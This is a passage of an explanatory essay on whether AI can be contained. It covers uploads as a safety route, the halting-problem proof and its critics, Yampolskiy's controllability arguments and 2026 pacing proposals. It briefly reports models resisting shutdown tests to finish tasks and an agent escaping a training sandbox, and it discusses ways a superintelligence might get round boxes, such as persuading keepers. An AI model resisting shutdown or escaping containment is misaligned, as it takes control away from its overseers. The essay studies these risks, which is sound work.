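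Learning is harder to copy. Most brain models keep the strength of their synapses fixed, so they can react but can't form new memories, which a safety team would need to do its work. Scientists would have to know the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. They can't easily observe these changes, because the methods that show a synapse in enough detail also destroy it. Small errors in the rules could matter too, since antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. The LessWrong memo warns that a copy with slightly wrong rules might be "effectively drunk or insane".

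Nobody has faithfully emulated even the roundworm, although scientists have had its wiring map for about 40 years. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes the best effort, BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of one of the worm's circuits to a simulated body and reproduces basic movements. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Januszewski and Jain wrote in *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) that modelling a whole human brain "remains out of reach".

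### Late arrivals in a world built for AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected uploads to arrive after AI. That now looks right, since AI agents already do much of a programmer's job and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. AI may speed up work on emulation, but it can't remove the slow physical steps. Laboratory neurons take months to mature, and a careful team would test the whole process on mice before cutting up a human brain. The memo therefore forecasts the first human emulation at least a year or so after AI reaches human level, even with AI's help and billions of dollars.

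Moravec also thought uploads would do badly against artificial minds, because the human mind evolved to run a body in a physical world. He compared an upload to a diver plodding along in a heavy suit among dolphins. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he concluded uploads could compete only by becoming something very different from a human.

The memo puts a detailed brain emulation at between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, but cites an estimate of 10¹⁵ for the useful thinking a brain does. If both figures are right, the computers that run one upload could run 300 to 1,000 AIs of the same ability. The upload could narrow the gap by replacing its slowest parts, perhaps starting with the regions that control muscles it no longer has. But each replacement would make the upload less like the person who was copied for her values.

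The memo's best case for uploads is one in which governments have stopped AI development, so uploads wouldn't have to compete. A pause would give scientists time to make the copies and the copies time to work. The copies would still have to finish before the pause collapsed, and until then most of the protection would come from the pause itself.

Research on uploading might also speed up AI that isn't human. In his 2014 book, Bostrom worried that engineers who understood some of the brain's methods would use them in a machine long before anyone could copy a whole person. Any AI developer could use the brain's general rules of learning, but scientists would capture an individual's values last, because those lie in the details of her wiring. This objection is weaker now, because developers have since built very capable AI without a map of the human brain. By the memo's estimate, spending $100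 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

Even if uploads came first, somebody would probably still build a superintelligent AI later, so people would go through two dangerous changes instead of one. If going straight to AI carried a 30 per cent risk of disaster and the arrival of uploads carried a 10 per cent risk, uploading first would be safer only if the uploads cut the later risk from AI to below about 22 per cent.

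### Selection among copies

Starting with good people doesn't ensure that most uploads will resemble them. Hanson explored this problem in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). An employer who needs another engineer can copy one in moments, and will keep doing so until an engineer's wage falls to about the cost of running the computer. Uploads who dislike being copied will soon be a tiny minority. If one upload in 1,000 doubles its numbers every month and the rest refuse to be copied, its copies will outnumber the others after 10 months and make up 99.9 per cent of all uploads after 20. Hanson expected this process to favour capable people who would work for very little and value life even when it was hard. He didn't regard that as a disaster, because he thought such lives could be well worth living.

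Shulman added that competition would favour copies willing to be deleted. An employer could start a fresh, rested copy of an accountant every morning and delete it every evening, so the accountant would never need a holiday. Most people would refuse such a job, but someone who thought of all her copies as one self might accept it, because she would expect that self to survive each deletion. A large group of such copies would work together extremely well, but it would be dangerous if it turned against everyone else, because its members would trust one another completely and would not fear deletion.

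In Bostrom's version, the copies gradually stop being conscious. His worry about people handing their skills to unconscious modules applies especially to uploads, because they are already software and could replace a part without surgery. If they all did so to stay competitive, the economy might keep growing after the last conscious being had gone, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children".

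The organisers of a small safety team could avoid all this while they held the only copies, because they would decide who was copied and what anyone could change. Once uploads were common, governments would have to limit copying by law. That law would have to cover every computer large enough to run a person, and anyone who stole one file could start the process again.

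## Can any outside control hold? The general arguments and their critics

A safeguard that fails in one design might work in a better one, so some writers have looked for arguments that cover every outside control. Chalmers's argument against leakproof worlds came close, but it covers only systems that people observe. The most formal attempt comes from the theory of computation.

### Harm and the halting problem

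In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out to prove that total containment is impossible. Their proof concerns a perfect harm-checker, which would read any program and its input data and always report correctly whether running the program would harm people. Keepers could use it to run every harmless program and block every harmful one, but the proof shows that nobody can build such a checker.

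The proof relies on a result that Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs finish, or "halt", and others run for ever. Turing proved that no program can determine which will happen for every possible program and input. If such a halting-checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

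Alfonseca and his co-authors then tie harm to halting:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. This new program is harmful exactly if T halts on I.
4. A perfect harm-checker would therefore reveal whether T halts. It could do so for every T and every I, which Turing proved impossible.

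For instance, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The combined program is harmful if and only if the conjecture is false, so the checker would have to settle the conjecture to classify the program.

To apply this to superintelligence, the paper assumes that such a machine can run any program an ordinary computer can run, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. It follows that no single procedure can decide in every case whether the machine is safe.

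### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. A spreadsheet that runs macros can run any program, so the theorem applies to spreadsheets as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what the machine could do, not on the theorem.

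A month after the paper, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure that can check every program, whereas engineers need to check particular programs. Anyone can see that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is harmless. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

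The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used to show the difficulty, now supports CSER. The problem is to find how much a very simple program with n internal states can do before it halts, and no general method solves it for every n. The 2021 paper noted that no analysis had succeeded on about 40 programs with five states. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They decided whether each of 181,385,789 programs halts, and proved with a computer proof assistant that the longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. So people can sometimes solve every case of an undecidable problem up to a certain size, but the work gets harder very quickly as the size grows. The 2021 paper cites a six-state program that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting, and a modern AI system is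 vastly more complicated than that program.

A checker can also leave some cases undecided. Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, describe checkers that report "halt", "non-halt" or "unknown". Keepers could build a harm-checker the same way and run only the programs it proves safe. The theorem allows this because it rules out only a checker that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. For example, a checker that blocks every program never passes a harmful one, though it is useless.

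This also affects how to read the 2021 paper's concession that the best that keepers can hope for is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". All of those errors could be harmless programs that the checker blocks. The 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues), lacks this concession and calls containment itself impossible, whereas the 2021 version calls "total containment" impossible.

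Keepers can limit the running time too. If they will cut the power after a trillion steps, they only need to know whether the program does harm before then, and a checker can test whether T halts in that time by running it. Iyad Rahwan, one of the co-authors, objected in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that people wouldn't know whether a containment program was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it. A deadline solves this, because the keepers can treat a missing answer as "unknown" and block the program.

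The halting problem is solvable in principle for any real computer. Its memory is finite, so it must eventually halt or return to an exact earlier state and repeat itself. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, so the obstacle to checking real machines is the amount of computation required.

CSER also suggested building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already addressed this idea. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, works for restricted jobs such as train scheduling, but they thought a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty would need the state of the whole world as its input. CSER replied that useful problems aren't arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program,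 and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

CSER is right about the logic, and it accepts that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice. A bigger practical difficulty is that the second step of the proof treats harm as a single labelled operation. In reality, a true answer about a drug may cause harm by leading a company to build a dangerous laboratory. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers such cases, and without one a checker can't prove that a program won't cause them.

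The 2021 paper also argued that people may not be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived. It relied on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this use of the theorem. The theorem concerns the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, but the same output may be harmless on a screen and deadly when it controls a weapon. Even where the theorem applies, people can examine one machine at a time, just as they can recognise a strong chess player without a test that works on every possible player.

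### Yampolskiy's wider claim

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy gathered arguments from many fields that people can't fully control advanced AI. He illustrated four kinds of control with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes him to the gym because he would benefit from the exercise. As the car's judgment replaces the passenger's, the passenger becomes safer but has less say. Yampolskiy concluded that no arrangement gives people both complete safety and complete control.

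He added the paradox that a perfectly obedient machine, if ordered to disobey, breaks the order whatever it does. This shows that nothing can obey every conceivable order, but that includes soldiers, and armies manage to control them. The car example also shows less than it seems to. A passenger whose car stops at the next safe place has given up very little control, and most people would prefer that car to one that stopped on the motorway.

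Yampolskiy has a better reason for insisting on perfection. People might never recover from one failure to control a superintelligence, so even a small risk matters if it continues for ever. A steady 1 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. But if people learned enough to halve the risk every year, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Eventual failure is close to certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. The risk may not fall that fast, since the machines will be getting more capable while people learn.

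Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Yampolskiy could agree that these things affect the odds and still doubt that developers can keep doing them well enough as their models become smarter than they are.

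### The move nobody foresees

A less formal argument has probably persuaded more people than the theorem. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare humanity to an amateur playing against the chess program Stockfish. The amateur can't predict Stockfish's moves, because then he would play as well as Stockfish, but he can predict that he will lose. Similarly, if people can't think of an escape route, that is poor evidence that a superintelligence won't find one.

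The argument needs four premises:

1. The machine wants something that the constraint prevents.
2. At least one way round the constraint exists.
3. The machine can find it with the information and time it has.
4. The machine can use it before the keepers respond.

A chess game between Stockfish and an amateur meets all four conditions, but many contests don't. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can draw with any opponent, however clever, because correct play can't be beaten. In chess, a competent beginner with a king and queen can checkmate a lone king from almost any position, even when Stockfish is moving the lone king, because no sequence of moves can save it.

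Missing information can defeat intelligence just as thoroughly. A one-time pad scrambles a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every message of that length is then equally likely, so a superintelligence that has only the scrambled text can do no better than guess. If a lock has a random eight-digit code and seals itself after ten wrong attempts, a machine that knows nothing about the code has one chance in ten million of opening it. Intelligence alone also can't get a machine through a physical barrier such as a concrete wall.

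These protections hold only if the keepers' assumptions are correct. One-time pads are mathematically unbreakable if each is used only once, but in the 1940s Soviet clerks used some of them twice, and American codebreakers read some of the messages. Similarly, a machine that can't guess the eight-digit code may be able to persuade someone who knows it to reveal it.

People may also not know all the rules. Yudkowsky has used the example of sending the plans for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Skilled craftsmen might build it, check every part, and still be surprised when cold air came out, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. Likewise, an engineer might understand every component of a design produced by a superintelligence and still miss what the whole does.

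The argument's strength therefore depends on how much the keepers know about the machine's possible moves. They know nearly all of them if a sealed computer produces only mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks. The comparison with Stockfish is fair for an agent with an internet connection and thousands of users, because the keepers know very few of its possible moves. But the chance of a move nobody can see isn't enough by itself to reject a safeguard, since people could raise the same objection to every safeguard ever built. The objection deserves more weight where investigators keep finding new flaws, as they do in the software that isolates untrusted programs.

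The argument also seems to count against giving the machine good goals, because its designers might have made a mistake there that nobody can see. But a machine that wants to escape will search for a flaw in its box, while one with roughly the right goals has no reason to look for ways to defeat its designers.

### Why early writers turned to goals

Even a perfect box restrains only the machine inside it. Babcock and his co-authors saw containment as a way to gain time, but a rival may use that time to build a machine with no box. Constraints also make a machine less useful, so the careful project is likely to fall behind.

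In 2026 people usually frame this objection around countries, asking whether American limits on AI would simply let China win. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If the leader stopped, a hypothetical rival that was nine months behind and owed half its speed to copying would need 18 months to catch up instead of nine. That would double the time available for safety work, but the rival would still catch up, so Lifland and colleagues want domestic rules to grow into international ones.

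Early writers turned to the machine's goals because good goals might do more than delay the danger. A machine that doesn't want to harm people stays safe if it escapes, if somebody copies it or if it becomes more capable. It might also help stop somebody else's dangerous machine, which a sealed one can't easily do.

But good goals are hard to write down. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Alfonseca and colleagues list the assumptions behind such laws: that programmers are willing to build them in and know how, and that the machine can't get beyond them. Asimov wrote stories about how the laws go wrong. Taken literally, the clause about inaction would require robots to stop people from smoking or riding motorcycles. In an example from Bostrom that the 2021 paper repeats, a machine told to maximise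 happiness destroys all life on Earth and runs fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

Wiener used the story of the monkey's paw, a charm that grants three wishes. A man wishes for £200, and his son's employer pays it to him as compensation for the son's death. The wish was clear and the man got exactly what he asked for, but he had left out nearly everything he cared about.

Indirect normativity avoids the need for a complete list by giving the machine a procedure, such as working out what people would want after long reflection. Somebody still has to decide whose wishes count, how long they reflect and what may influence them. If the designers get this wrong, the machine will follow the wrong procedure, just as it would have followed a wrong list. Because of the treacherous turn, they can't confirm that they got it right just by watching the machine behave well.

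Bostrom therefore wanted both kinds of control. Constraints would contain the machine while people worked on its goals, and its makers would rely on good goals once it became too strong to constrain. This is sensible, but the makers have to get the goals right before the constraints fail, and they may not know when that will be.

### Which early assumptions have held

Omohundro and Armstrong usually reasoned about a machine with an explicit utility function, but nobody wrote one for the leading systems of 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes how a model first learns to predict text in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve scientific problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards, but the model's aims are whatever the training happened to produce.

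This is a problem for proposals that depend on editing a utility function, such as Armstrong's compensation for shutdown, which needs a score that engineers can add points to. But today's models understand ordinary language well, so they are unlikely to misread a request for paperclips as an order to use up the Earth. The monkey's paw story fits them less well than it fit the machines Wiener had in mind. Still, understanding what people mean doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, and in the shutdown tests an unfinished task was enough to make some models resist.

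In many early scenarios, a single secret project pulled far ahead of everyone else. In 2026 several companies compete in public, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements of how fast their models improve. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Outsiders can learn from the failures of many systems, which they couldn't do with one hidden machine. But the companies still make important decisions in private, and competition gives them less time to act on what they learn.

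The assumption of a sudden ascent is harder to judge. Models have improved over years, and there has been nothing like Bostrom's jump from human level to superintelligence within days. But progress has been much faster than many experts expected. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021) that experts thought human-level AI might take another century or more.

It may also be speeding up. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity went from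 falling about 2 per cent a year to falling about 14 per cent. The figures come from one company and its own code, and the faster period is less than a year long. They are consistent with either the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-off improvement in training.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), however, report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid. If that gap lasts, machines may speed up parts of AI research without taking it over.

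### Stop, slow down or adapt

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on developing smarter-than-human AI, with the computing power needed to build it gathered in places that inspectors can monitor. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so end up with machines whose goals nobody chose. They add that a method that worked on weak machines would have to work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake.

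This case is strongest if machines go from weak to overwhelming in one step. If they improve gradually, developers can learn from many smaller failures, including the escapes and cheating of 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people can learn little about a machine able to win by studying one too weak to do so. Nobody can rule this out, but it would be surprising if developers learned nothing from the failures of slightly weaker machines. A ban would also need almost every capable country to take part, though this is a reason to doubt the remedy rather than the danger.

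Amodei wants to slow AI development, and Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop but only slows to 85. Under an assumption he calls optimistic, six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level, so the waiting periods would add at most 84 days. Amodei called the promise a "first small step" and an experiment, and said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

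In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI can become. They defend continued progress but warn that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They go further than many early writers, who hoped that good goals would be enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

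Their plan amounts to stunting and ability tripwires for a whole industry. If every leading company accepted the same limit, none would fall behind the others by obeying it, which answers part of the objection about rivals. When an agent escaped from a training sandbox in September, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models, which it says put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

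OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's figures, but he thinks perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after pretraining and leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had far more reinforcement learning and was much better at writing software. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a company could make its model worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at anything dangerous. These objections apply to using perplexity alone, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed combining it with other measurements.

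Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think both the optimists and the industry's fiercest critics pay too little attention to the rest of society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform much of life, but at a pace that people and organisations will set. Even if AI discovers new drugs faster, for instance, companies will still need years of clinical trials unless regulators find better ways to test the drugs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea that AI is something like a separate species, and compared AI to electricity and the internet.

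They want many defences against AI risks, including alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Their approach answers the objection about somebody else's machine better than a box does. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail has some protection from every attacker, whoever built the AI and whatever its goals.

Resilience is less reassuring against a machine that could plan around many defences at once. The delays Kapoor and his co-authors describe come partly from laws and professional rules, which a machine trying to take power might ignore. It would still have to build things, move them and get people to cooperate, which would take time and give others a chance to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would find a way round such obstacles, while Kapoor and his co-authors expect them to keep limiting even very capable AI.
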